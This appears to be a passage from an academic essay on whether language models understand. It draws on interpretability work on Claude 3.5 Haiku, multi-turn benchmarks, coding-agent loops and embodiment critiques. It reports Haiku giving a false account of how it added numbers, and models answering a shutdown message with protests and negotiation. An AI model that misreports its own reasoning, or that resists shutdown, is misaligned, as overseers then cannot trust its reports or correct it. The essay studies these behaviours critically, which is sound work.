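Large language models are harder to examine than Othello-GPT because nobody knows in advance what to look for, and because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, addressed these problems by building a second network that approximately imitates Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. This network has 30 million "features", most of them inactive at any moment. Many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer. They treated each tracing as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on Haiku itself.

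In one test, the researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing suggested that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Haiku printed "Sacramento". So the state was a real intermediate step, although the tracing showed that a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" was active as well.

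In another test, Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. Anthropic had guessed that the model would write word by word without much forethought and find a rhyme at the end. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green" from another poem, the line tended to end in "green" instead. The same intervention at other points in the text had no effect.

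Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples to show that these mechanisms exist, not to measure how often models use them.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui also looked for advance planning, using rhyming couplets in three model families with public weights: Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In all three, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the model's activations at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. The probes alone would have suggested planning in all three families, but interventions showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on the information the probes had found.

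*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model counts as planning only if its representation of a later word helps to produce both that word and the earlier words that lead up to it. Some models met this standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" made them print "an" instead of "a", and removing the feature changed the output. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

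There is also indirect evidence that a model can settle the conclusion of an argument before generating the steps. When a prompt hints at a wrong answer, models often print a chain of reasoning that justifies it. *What's the plan?* (2026) points out that in these cases the suggested answer must already be influencing the model before it prints the reasoning.

So a system can form something like a plan during training without anyone giving it one. But "rabbit" settled only where the line would end. Haiku still had to work out the words leading up to it, each in light of the ones before, much as the Trukese navigator works out his way to an island. This fits Suchman's account of action fairly well, but it fits less well with the inference that a language model must be responding only to its immediate situation because developers give it no plans. Pengi's attacks only looked planned, but the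 intervention on Haiku gives a reason to think that it did plan.

### What a model can report

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's explanations of its own work could be much less reliable than SHRDLU's. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ended in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

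The simplest explanation is that the model learned to add from one part of its training and to explain addition from what people write about it, with nothing connecting the two. People also give inaccurate accounts of how they reached a conclusion, as the federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment did, but at least some people do carry the 1 when they add.

Later work at Anthropic suggests that models can report some of their internal states more readily than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures the effect of an internal state on what the model eventually prints,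 averaged over many contexts. The lens can therefore identify concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", even if it doesn't print them. The researchers call these states the J-space.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares patterns in Claude's J-space with the brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning, as opposed to the activity that controls breathing. In one example, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic also reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex abilities.

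This is better evidence of a general concept than a feature that helps with only one kind of question. The orbit network behaved as if it had a different law for each sample, while a single copy of "France" apparently serves several purposes. The result may also help explain the arithmetic case, if the two paths run outside the part of the network that feeds into reports. This is speculative because the arithmetic experiment used an older model and a different method.

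The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop a version of the theory, responded to the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They say they corresponded with one of the Anthropic researchers while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is informed but not wholly independent. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has experiences. For the narrower question of inner models, the reproduction matters more than that conclusion, because it shows that outsiders, who can't inspect Claude's weights, can try the method on open models.

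### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which a model correctly answers questions that would normally show that a person understands a concept, such as a request to explain it, but cannot use the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which are fake house fronts put up to impress a visitor.

The argument starts from how exams work. A teacher can't ask a pupil about every poem, so she asks a few questions that nobody is likely to answer correctly without understanding the topic. This works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, most of which teachers have seen before. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may pass an exam written for people and still not understand the concept.

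In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, though it could then recognize that the word didn't rhyme. A person who gave that explanation might write a bad poem, but would be very unlikely to make that mistake.

The argument is a more serious challenge to benchmarks than the clue words that helped BERT. Researchers could remove those words, but the argument applies even to questions without such flaws, because a correct answer supports different conclusions about a person and a model.

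This doesn't show that the model's explanation was empty, because people also find some uses of a concept harder than others. A driving instructor may explain clearly how to control a skid and still fail to control one. Rhyme may also be unusually hard for language models, since they receive tokens rather than sounds. The models in the study are several generations old as of late 2026, so its failure rates may not hold for current ones. A retest would have to cover both explaining a concept and using it, because better explanations alone would not show that the gap had closed.

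The experiments on internal states suggest that such a gap could arise if a network has separate mechanisms for describing a concept and applying it, and training never connected them. The arithmetic case involved a correct calculation and a wrong description of it, while the rhyme scheme was described correctly but misapplied.

### Degrees of understanding

The results are so mixed that a yes-or-no answer to whether language models have inner models would be misleading. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose three levels of understanding, each of which consists of connecting things.

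At the first level, a model connects different appearances of the same thing. For example, a single feature might respond to rabbits in a recipe, a vet's report and a children's story. At the second level, the model connects such features to represent facts, such as that Dallas is in Texas, and tracks changes, as Othello-GPT does when discs change colour. At the third, it replaces separate facts with a principle that links them. For example, a network that has memorized the answers to many sums may, with further training, develop a method that works for all of them.

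Beckmann and Queloz don't think this makes models understand as people do. They emphasize that models often use several mechanisms in parallel for one task, as Haiku did when it found the capital of Texas both directly and by first identifying the state.

The levels make some of the disagreements easier to describe. The taxi network partly reached the second level, since a probe could usually recover the taxi's location, but it lacked the principle that the turns available at a place don't depend on how one got there. The orbit network that fitted ellipses is harder to classify, because it had a general method for continuing orbits but not the law from which the method follows. The scheme also allows a model to be at different levels in different subjects, which seems right for people too; many good cooks, for example, know that bread needs yeast without knowing what yeast does.

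A critic may object that these findings describe only structures, and that a structure is a representation only if the system uses it as one. The weaker form of this objection reasonably requires that the structure affect what the system does. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can make an inner model look sounder than it is, and in two of the three families that Ma and Rui studied, the information about the rhyme was present but unused. Othello-GPT's board and Haiku's "Texas" do meet the requirement, because changing them changed the output in the way that a different board or a different state would require.

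The stronger form of the objection requires the system to treat the structure as something that can be wrong about the world. SHRDLU never compared its entry (SUPPORT B1 B2) with anything outside its own store. Othello-GPT does slightly better. When Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc in only one layer, later layers sometimes changed it back, because they drew again on the unaltered numbers for earlier moves. The researchers had to repeat the change layer by layer to make it last. This is a kind of correction, but it only brings the network's board back into line with the list of moves. If someone had typed the list incorrectly, the network could not have checked it against the actual board.

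## Whether language-model agents act from plans or from situations

Unlike Othello-GPT, a language model running as an agent can often check its text against something outside the text, because it can open a file or run a program and read the result. This makes the agent a better candidate than the photocopier for what Suchman called situated action. "Understanding" here again means competent use that includes repair, as it did for Suchman.

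### The loop

Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects of their actions and use this feedback to adapt. Suppose Maya, who runs a small theatre's website, types to a coding agent, "The confirmation emails show the wrong time. Please fix it." The harness, the ordinary code around the model, puts her message into a long text with general instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model continues the text with a task list: find the code that writes the emails, correct the time, run the tests. It then produces a request to search the files for "confirmation". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and gives the whole text back to the model, which produces a request to open one of the files.

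After a few more rounds, the model changes a line and has the harness run the tests. One test fails, and the error message goes into the text like everything else. The model adds an item to its list and changes another line. When the tests pass, it prints a summary for Maya instead of another request to the harness, and the loop stops.

The model keeps nothing from one round to the next, so its only record of what it has done is the text and the changed files. If the text gets too long, the harness has to shorten it, which may remove something Maya said at the start.

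### What the written plan does

A second program carried out Shakey's plan step by step, but no program carries out the agent's task list this way. The list, like the error message, affects the next step only by being part of the text from which the model computes its next token. The model can skip an item or do something that isn't on the list.

This is close to Suchman's own account of plans. In *Talk with Machines, Redux*, Suchman (2021) described a plan as a resource for acting and communicating that people make beforehand, refer to along the way, and sometimes cite afterward to explain how things went. The agent's list can be used in the same ways. She repeated that even a successful plan leaves people something to work out on the spot, which here includes what "correct the time" requires in this particular file.

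It is less clear whether an agent's account of its work can be trusted. In the same publication Suchman recalled an example from Harvey Sacks, in which visitors to a trade show watch a machine that gives a running commentary on its own operation. The visitors have to relate the commentary to what they can see the machine doing, and Maya has the same problem with the agent. She can check its tool calls because the harness records them. For example, she can check a claim in the summary that the tests passed by looking up whether they ran. The agent's stated reasons are harder to check. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added numbers, so a note such as "the bug must be in the time zone" is only weak evidence of what led the agent to change that line.

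Still, a note can affect what the agent does next even if it misdescribes what came before. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gave models mathematics problems over several messages and removed their earlier replies from the text. Some models that had gone wrong then answered correctly. In one case, a detail the model had invented early on spread through several later replies. In another, faulty reasoning from earlier rounds led the model to conclude the problem was impossible.

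A model can use its own earlier text as a resource, but it can also mistake guesses in that text for facts about the situation. Deleting its earlier replies isn't a general remedy, because the agent would also lose track of what it had tried. A more direct way to check whether a plan guides the agent would be to remove one item, such as running the tests, from the list halfway through. If the agent still runs the tests, that item wasn't what made it run them.

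Another way to separate plans from situations is to change the rules during a task. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) tracked which group of tools agents used after such a change. When the new rule was one Claude Opus 4.8 had not yet met, only 34% of its choices on average came from the correct group, because it kept adding tools from other groups. When an earlier rule returned, the figure was 97%. The agent evidently responded to the change, but it adopted a way of working much more readily if it had used it before. There were only six runs of each kind, and GPT-5.5 returned to the old rule less cleanly.

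### Maya's request in four columns

Suchman's four columns can show where an agent's access to the situation has improved since 1985. Suppose a play starts at 7.30 and the doors open at 7.00. The emails give the time as 7.30, so everyone arrives at once and the queue delays the performance. Maya wants them to give 7.00 instead.

| What doesn't reach the agent | What reaches the agent | What Maya sees | What may explain the output |
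|---|---|---|---|
| The queue at the door | "The confirmation emails show the wrong time" | A list with the item "correct the time" | People who report a wrong time often mean a programming error |
| She takes the item to mean "change it to 7.00" | No objection | The names of the files the agent opens | One file converts times between time zones, a common source of errors |
| She is on the phone to a customer | A failed test, then a pass | "Fixed. Emails now use local time." | The tests cover time zones but not doors |
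| She sends herself an email and groans | "It still says 7.30" | A question, or another change to the time zone | The text contains both her complaint and the agent's earlier diagnosis |

The first three rows are a garden path like the one Suchman filmed. The main difference is in the last row, where Maya's complaint gets into the second column, while the copier users' questions stayed in the first. If the agent replies, "Should it give the time when the doors open?", it and Maya have repaired the misunderstanding, which the copier could not have done.

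The agent also has far better evidence about the results of its own actions than the copier had. Suchman said in 1986 that the copier's designers had built it so that users' actions reached it "through a pin-hole". The agent can read every line of the program and every error message, but it has about as little information about the theatre as the copier had about the office. Maya could give it access to the complaints inbox, but someone would first have to realize that the complaints were relevant.

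The copier's users could see much more than the machine could detect. With agents, this asymmetry has partly reversed. An agent may open forty files while Maya answers the phone, and she may read only its summary. If it has misunderstood something in the code, she will have trouble noticing.

The fourth column has changed too. Suchman could fill it with the designer's reasons, but nobody decided that "wrong time" would mean a time-zone error, so Maya's entries are guesses. To test them, she would have to change the text the agent reads, for example by hiding the file about time zones, and run the agent again.

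### When a request arrives in pieces

The agent receives Maya's complaint, but it also has to use it well. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use information that arrives late. The study took 600 instructions that models usually handle well and split each into pieces. In one, a boy named Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get 60. The split version begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and later messages supply the rate, the target and finally the melting. A model that answers before the last message will get three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt each hour.

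Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and database queries. They ran each instruction ten times in each condition, for more than 200,000 conversations. Performance was on average 39% lower when models received the instruction in pieces over several messages. When a model got the same pieces as a list in a single message, it kept about 95% of its original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

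Laban and colleagues also separated a model's best results from its consistency. For each instruction, they compared the 90th-percentile score across the ten runs with the 10th-percentile score. The 90th-percentile score fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation went.

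The models often proposed a complete answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then held on to it. The two models that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Their longer replies left more room for assumptions.

Repeating the user's messages helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when given the full instruction and 59.1 when given it in pieces. Adding a final message that restated everything raised the lower score to 76.6, but this works only if somebody knows which message is the last. The final message is a good example of what Suchman suggested in her 1986 talk, that designers were engineering alternatives to the way people talk rather than simulating it.

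The experiment's findings about repair are limited because its simulated users were meant to supply missing facts, not to point out mistakes. A real customer might say "No, you've forgotten the melting", which is a clearer signal of a mistake than a new fact. But every simulated conversation eventually included enough information, and real ones may not, so Laban and colleagues think their results probably understate the problem.

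### Asking before answering

An agent could avoid Maya's garden path by asking which time she wanted. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) studied whether models do this by giving them the opening of a human conversation and comparing their next reply with the human one. The models' replies were 77.5% less likely to contain grounding acts, such as clarifying questions. "Grounding" here means establishing mutual understanding, not connecting words with things.

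*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat to conversations in which a person played the assistant. The researchers had a language model label the turns and checked a sample by hand. Chatbots and human assistants both asked for or offered clarification in about 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6% of their turns with chatbots and 3% with people. The chatbots seem to have needed clarification more than the human assistants did, since users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with chatbots and only 3% with people.

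This comparison isn't exact, because the people in the human conversations had different and perhaps clearer tasks. The chatbots also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A long answer that covers several interpretations can partly replace asking the user what she meant, although she then has to find the part that applies to her.

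Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 opening messages in the ChatGPT conversations. Each message calls for a clarifying question, a follow-up question or simply an answer. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% accuracy, which is worse than choosing among the three at random. They nearly always answered without asking anything, so they responded correctly to about 96% of the messages that needed no question but only about 2% of the others.

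Not all of these count as failures of understanding. In the test, the expected reply to "What causes tailbone pain?" is a clarifying question, but many people would rather have a list of causes. The expected replies came from a program that predicted how users would continue, not from asking the users what they wanted. The score of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose to 54% when that program signaled when to ask. This shows that the model can ask questions when prompted, but the program had done the harder part of recognizing when a question is worth the interruption.

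### Newer models

Most of these results are from models released before the middle of 2025. Later tests suggest the problem has shrunk for some models but has not gone away. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated the experiment with divided questions on systems that can look up documents. Most still did worse. Some failed to find the right document when the question was given as a series of clues in conversation, while others found it but didn't use it properly. At least one model kept nearly all of its performance, so the loss isn't inevitable for language models.

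*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models with users who also revised what they had said or switched to a different request. This is closer to what Suchman filmed, since people often find out what they want by trying something. The models included GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and the largest relative losses were around 30%. Some agents did particularly badly on programming tasks. GPT-5.1 often used all 100 of its allowed tool calls without finishing.

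*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a similar decline with real patients' questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. These figures are harder to interpret than those of Laban and colleagues, because a patient's second question may be more difficult than her first. Comparing the models with doctors answering the same series of questions would help to separate the effect of harder questions from that of a longer conversation.

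### What success on long tasks shows

Agents can now complete much longer tasks than before. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In its tests, the length at which agents succeed half the time has grown from minutes to hours within a few years.

Such growth is good evidence that agents don't merely carry out a plan written at the start. In several hours of programming, tests fail for reasons that nobody could have listed beforehand, and an agent that couldn't revise its approach would soon get stuck. If Suchman's claim is that machines can't adjust a plan to circumstances, the success of these agents refutes it for circumstances that appear in files and error messages.

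But a test that scores agents automatically usually needs a goal stated in advance. A program's error messages may be obscure, but its requirements don't change during the task the way a person's can. Programming agents had difficulty with changing requests, which suggests that adapting to a program and adapting to a person are partly separate abilities. An agent could work alone on Maya's website for ten hours and do excellent work on the wrong problem.

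Agents also do less well when others are acting in the same place. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer while the activities of several agents conflict. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 28.7% of all tasks and 18.6% of the hardest ones. Its average score was 66.8%, which suggests that it often got most of a task right but still failed. Giving Claude Opus 5 more time to reason raised its pass rate only from 23.5% to 25.2%, a difference within the margin of error. These results show that current agents have trouble in a shared, changing setting, but without scores for people it's hard to say how much of the trouble comes from the tasks.

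### Whether a test contains a situation

The sociologists Noortje Marres and Philippe Sormani doubt that tests of this kind can show what their makers claim. In *Testing 'AI'* (2023), they distinguish a scenario from a situation. Engineers who test driverless cars prepare thousands of scenarios, such as a birthday cake falling out of the back of a van. They specify everything relevant in advance so that they can tell whether the car did the right thing. In a situation, according to Marres, the people involved may not yet agree on what is going on. She calls this ambiguity constitutive, meaning that it is part of social life and not just a lack of information.

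Marres's main example is a 2017 trial of self-driving cars in Coventry. The trial was publicised as an investigation of how the cars would interact with other road users, but a passer-by's video showed fences, traffic cones, a guard and some puzzled pedestrians. She concludes that the performance should be attributed to the whole arrangement, not to the car alone. Sormani makes a related point about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A documentary shows the staff hiding the program's laptop under the table so the match would look like an ordinary contest between two players.

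These cases show how much work people do to make a machine look independent, but not how it would perform without that work or whether it will always need it. When an audience member asked Marres and Sormani why the evidence for such problems is so often anecdotal, Marres agreed that researchers need better methods for studying situations on a large scale.

Their contrast is also less sharp than it looks. Suchman's photocopier study was staged too, but she could still observe real situations because she had not decided beforehand what the users would take the instructions to mean. Researchers could test an agent in the same way by giving people like Maya a problem of their own, recording all four columns, and asking them a week later whether they got what they wanted. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* takes a small step in this direction, although its users are simulated and their changes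 of mind are planned.

Marres and Sormani answer no to their own question because they think the new systems still lack the grasp of context that their makers claim they have. They also answer yes, because bringing these systems into ordinary life creates new situations. In one example, a police officer in San Francisco walks around a badly parked car that has no driver to fine.

Suchman wrote in 2021 that the argument of her book "still holds" and that there had been "notably little progress" toward machines capable of social interaction. She argues that people make sense of an exchange together as it unfolds, and don't just recognize a meaning that is already there. The studies of repair give her some support, since even capable models often settle on a meaning too early and leave the user to correct it. But her remark about progress predates ChatGPT and is hard to accept now without qualification,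 because a machine that can be told "It still says 7.30" and ask a sensible question in reply is progress on the problem she described.

Suchman (2023) raised a different objection in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*. She argued that even critics of AI help to establish it as a single thing by debating what "it" can do, and she wanted them to look at particular techniques, where people use them and with what effects. This is useful advice about agents. One harness may show Maya the task list and wait for her approval, so she can say "I mean the doors" before anything changes. Another may run the same model overnight and send her a summary in the morning, so she can't correct the plan before the agent acts on it.

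## Whether understanding requires a body, a life or something at stake

If the agent on Maya's website gets the time wrong, Maya faces the queue at the theatre door, and nothing happens to the agent. Several critics think this difference keeps machines from understanding people, however well the machines use language. Their objection isn't about rules, so it applies to systems that learn from data as much as to SHRDLU. They mostly use "understanding" to mean caring and being answerable, but some also expect that a machine that doesn't care will fail to use language competently.

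### Haugeland and the embarrassing story

The best-known form of the objection is Haugeland's 1979 remark, which Smith cited, that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI* explain why he thought this mattered for language. In his view, some events make sense only because they enlarge or diminish a person's sense of self, through guilt, shame or embarrassment, and computers have no such sense of self. His example was that someone translating an account of an episode into German has to understand what was embarrassing about it. He concluded that, where language is concerned, nobody can separate the emotional side of a mind from its information processing.

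Suppose a woman tells a friend that she gave the speech at her boss's retirement party and called him Martin throughout, though his name is Michael. She adds that she took the stairs afterward because he was waiting for the lift. She never says she was embarrassed, but a listener who doesn't realize it won't understand what the stairs have to do with the speech.

Haugeland's argument has roughly these steps:

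1. Some stories make sense only to a listener who grasps what a character stands to lose, such as her dignity.
2. Only a listener who could lose something of that kind can grasp this.
3. A computer can't lose anything of that kind.
4. Therefore, a computer can't understand such stories.

Premise 2 is the weak premise, since a current language model will probably explain the stairs correctly and translate the story well, because people have written a great deal about embarrassment. A defender of Haugeland can reply that the model has learned only what people say about embarrassment. But if that is enough to translate the story, translation is no longer a good example of something that requires a self.

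A con man may also feel no shame yet know exactly how to exploit it in others. But he still wants money and fears prison, so he has something to lose. All people do, which makes premise 2 hard to test on them.

### Care and intelligence

Winograd took up Haugeland's remark in his reply (reprinted on the Brian Eno website More Dark Than Shark) to Evgeny Morozov's essay in Boston Review (2024). Morozov had complained that artificial intelligence was always about reaching goals. He noted that, for Heidegger, people notice how their world works when the hammer breaks and also when they get bored with hammering, and he wanted technology that supported such aimless, playful kinds of intelligence. Winograd answered that Morozov had left out care, and that "care is not a form of intelligence" but a foundation of human meaning. On this view, making machines playful instead of efficient would be no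 improvement if they still didn't care.

If care isn't a form of intelligence, a machine without it may still be intelligent. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* makes the stronger claim that human intelligence is grounded in what people care about. That may be true of people but not of every possible intelligence.

Winograd's own example also separates care from understanding. He describes a bureaucrat who says, "I understand your concern, but the rules say that you have to..." Winograd objects that such a system leaves no room for care about the person at the counter. But the bureaucrat may understand the concern. The example shows how much harm a system can do without care, which is a good reason for Winograd's recommendation that designers support human care, but it doesn't show a failure of comprehension.

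In *Care at the Edge of Automation*, the philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2025) writes that our tendency to care is "likely grounded" in our fragility and our dependence on one another as social, mortal, biological beings. To illustrate intelligence without care, he uses Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that makes paperclips as efficiently as possible. It converts the whole planet, people included, into paperclips without ever considering why its goal matters. The example works well as a criticism of the pursuit of efficiency, which is Rousse's purpose, but it doesn't suggest that understanding requires care, because such a machine would presumably have to understand people very well to defeat them.

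In his 2025 talk, Winograd described Grem, a cuddly toy with a chatbot inside. A four-year-old called Emma told Grem that she loved it, and it replied, "I love you too!" She later said that the family had to take good care of Grem because it was going to live with them for ever. Grem's reply was good English and suited the conversation, but only Emma would have minded if the other had disappeared.

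### Language among living people

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that using language depends on being a living, vulnerable creature. They start from enactivism, which explains minds through what living things do to keep themselves going. A body is always breaking down, and it survives only by acting, for example by finding food. But acting uses energy, which creates new needs. Enactivists call this condition precariousness. The idea is close to Maturana's structural coupling but puts more emphasis on how an organism can fail.

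Conversations are precarious too. People offend, bore or misunderstand one another, and a remark that settles one difficulty may create the next. Birhane and McGann therefore treat language as something people do together, not something a set of texts could contain. They compare texts to water taken from a river, which is no longer the river however much is taken. In their view, a language model has no body, takes no part in a shared activity, and has nothing at stake when it replies.

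Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak". Social media platforms automatically hide or demote posts that contain certain words, so users who needed to talk about death or sex work found substitutes, such as "unalive" for "dead" and "accountants" for "sex workers". The substitutes worked because other users shared the need and could guess the meaning. Birhane and McGann think a model could swap words if someone asked it to, but probably wouldn't do so unprompted, because it is under no pressure to keep a conversation going. They add that if models were under such pressure, we would probably already see them steering conversations toward what they "want" to talk about.

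Researchers could test this prediction by giving several agents a task that requires them to exchange messages, then blocking a word the agents need without telling them. If one agent invented a substitute and the others took it up, Birhane and McGann would be wrong about how such systems behave. Agents trained on task success might well do this, since the task would fail otherwise. Birhane and McGann could answer that the agents felt no urgency, but then they could no longer use algospeak as evidence of urgency in people.

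Birhane and McGann also say that we can learn no more about human language from a language model than we can learn about how hummingbirds fly from an Airbus. This is a fair warning to psychologists. But an Airbus does fly, so the comparison suggests that a machine might understand differently from people, not that it doesn't understand. To conclude that it doesn't, they need the premise that understanding is more like being alive, which an Airbus isn't, than like flying. They allow that engineers may one day build artificial users of language, but they deny that fluent text could be evidence of success.

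### Heidegger and the transformer

For Heidegger, care is the basic structure of human existence. People are concerned about their own future, and they know that it will end. Two recent papers use this idea to interpret the transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. In a transformer, each token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, and the network combines them with the formula

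$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The network multiplies one token's query by the keys of the others to get a score for each of them. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, to keep them from getting too large. Softmax, the formula that also turns a model's final scores into probabilities, then turns these scores into weights, which the network uses to average the values.

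Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, compares the query in a transformer with the way modern technology, according to Heidegger, demands that nature supply resources. Shakeri also likens the weights to anonymous public opinion, which Heidegger called "the They", because they put everything on a single scale. Shakeri calls this an interpretive mapping, not an identity. The mapping is a redescription that also fits many other things, such as a teacher's weighted average of exam marks. Nobody could use it to predict which questions a transformer will get wrong.

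Shakeri also argues that the absence of care is "genuinely explanatory". In one example, a hospital program cuts costs by denying treatment to expensive patients. Engineers would say somebody gave the program the wrong objective. Shakeri adds that the program had no way to ask whether it should be optimizing costs at all, whereas a manager who did the same thing might at least feel something was wrong.

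But Shakeri also says this isn't a causal alternative to the engineers' explanation, so it's unclear what the absence of care explains. Anyone who followed a printed table ranking patients by cost would deny treatment to the same people. And a current chatbot might well object if asked to write such a program. Shakeri could say that the chatbot was only repeating what caring people have written. But a theory that discounts a model's good behaviour in this way shouldn't treat its bad behaviour as evidence.

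Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, make claims that are easier to test. They think models produce false statements because they relate words only to other words and lack the care, mood and sense of time that would rule out absurd continuations. They predict that errors will cluster where care, mood and time matter. In one of their seven cases, GPT-4 continued a sentence about a man without his umbrella by having him reach for sunscreen because the forecast was for heavy rain. In another, they told GPT-4 that a flashlight was in the drawer and the batteries were on the shelf, and it said the flashlight was on the shelf.

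Seven selected examples can't show that errors cluster anywhere. That would take a comparison with errors in subjects such as chemistry, where mood and mortality make no difference. A simpler explanation for the flashlight mistake is that GPT-4 lost track of where things were. Othello-GPT learned to keep track of discs without caring about them. Ackermann and Emanuilov expect later improvements to come from extra tools and training that merely hide the problem. That expectation could prevent any good result from counting against their theory, so they propose testing models without those additions.

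Ackermann and Emanuilov also sent twelve models a message about being shut down, either on its own, after a fictional history of reasoning, or after a reminder that the model had no self or goals. They ran ten trials for each version and scored the replies automatically for protests, negotiation and emotional appeals. Ten of the twelve models produced more of these after the fictional history, and the reminder reduced them in most models. They conclude that the models were recombining human talk about survival. The experiment can't rule out that something was at stake for the models, but it does show that a model's plea to stay switched on is poor evidence of it.

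### Three separate claims

These critics often treat having a body, being alive and having something at stake as a package. They are separate requirements, and they have different consequences for a woman whom a stroke has left completely paralysed, a robot that a language model controls, and a program that learns from rewards:

| What understanding requires | The paralysed woman | The robot | The program |
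|---|---|---|---|
| A body that can act | Doesn't understand | May understand | Doesn't, if it handles only text |
| Being a self-maintaining organism | May understand | Doesn't understand | Doesn't understand |
| Having something at stake | May understand | May, if it can lose anything | May, if reward matters to it |

#### A body

Understanding doesn't require a body that can act now. Suppose a woman can't move but can hear. Her brother reads her a letter from the bank, and she realizes that she will have to sell her flat. She has understood the letter, even though she can't act on it or show that she has understood. The course text in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines* likewise notes that something can be intelligent even if it has never had the chance to show it.

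Perhaps understanding requires having had a body while learning language. Yet some children with severe paralysis from birth learn to understand speech, so learning can't require much movement. These children do feel hunger and pain, but someone who says that this is what matters has changed the claim from one about action to one about being alive.

Suppose a language model controls a robot with a camera, wheels and an arm. If a working body were enough for understanding, the model would understand "cup" while the arm was connected and stop understanding it when someone unplugged the arm. It is more plausible that handling cups during training teaches a model things that text can't. Researchers could test this by training two similar models, one on text alone and one that also learned by controlling a robot, and giving both unfamiliar problems such as getting a tray of full glasses through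 a swing door. If the text-only model did as well across many such problems, that would count against even this weaker claim.

#### An organism

The robot also returns to its charger when its battery is low, which looks a little like eating. But a flat battery only stops the robot until someone recharges it, while an animal that starves is dead. Engineers could remove this difference by giving the robot a memory that erases itself when the battery runs out. The robot would then have something to lose, but it's hard to see why this would help it understand the word "cup".

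An enactivist can reply that the danger would have to shape everything the robot learned from the beginning. Engineers could test that by training some robots under the threat of losing their memories and others without it. But if both groups used language equally well, an enactivist could still say that neither understood it, because neither was alive. No observation can count against that version of the claim, because it is now a decision about how to use the word "understand". Evidence can count against the claim only if it includes a prediction about what machines will fail to do, as it does in Birhane and McGann's discussion of algospeak.

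#### A stake

A program that learns by reward adjusts itself to increase a total such as

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the reward for the first step, $r_2$ the reward for the second, and so on. The number $\gamma$ is a little less than 1, so later rewards count for less. Shakeri points out that $\gamma$ keeps the sum finite and has nothing to do with mortality. When one attempt ends, the program begins another, so it has in effect "infinite lives".

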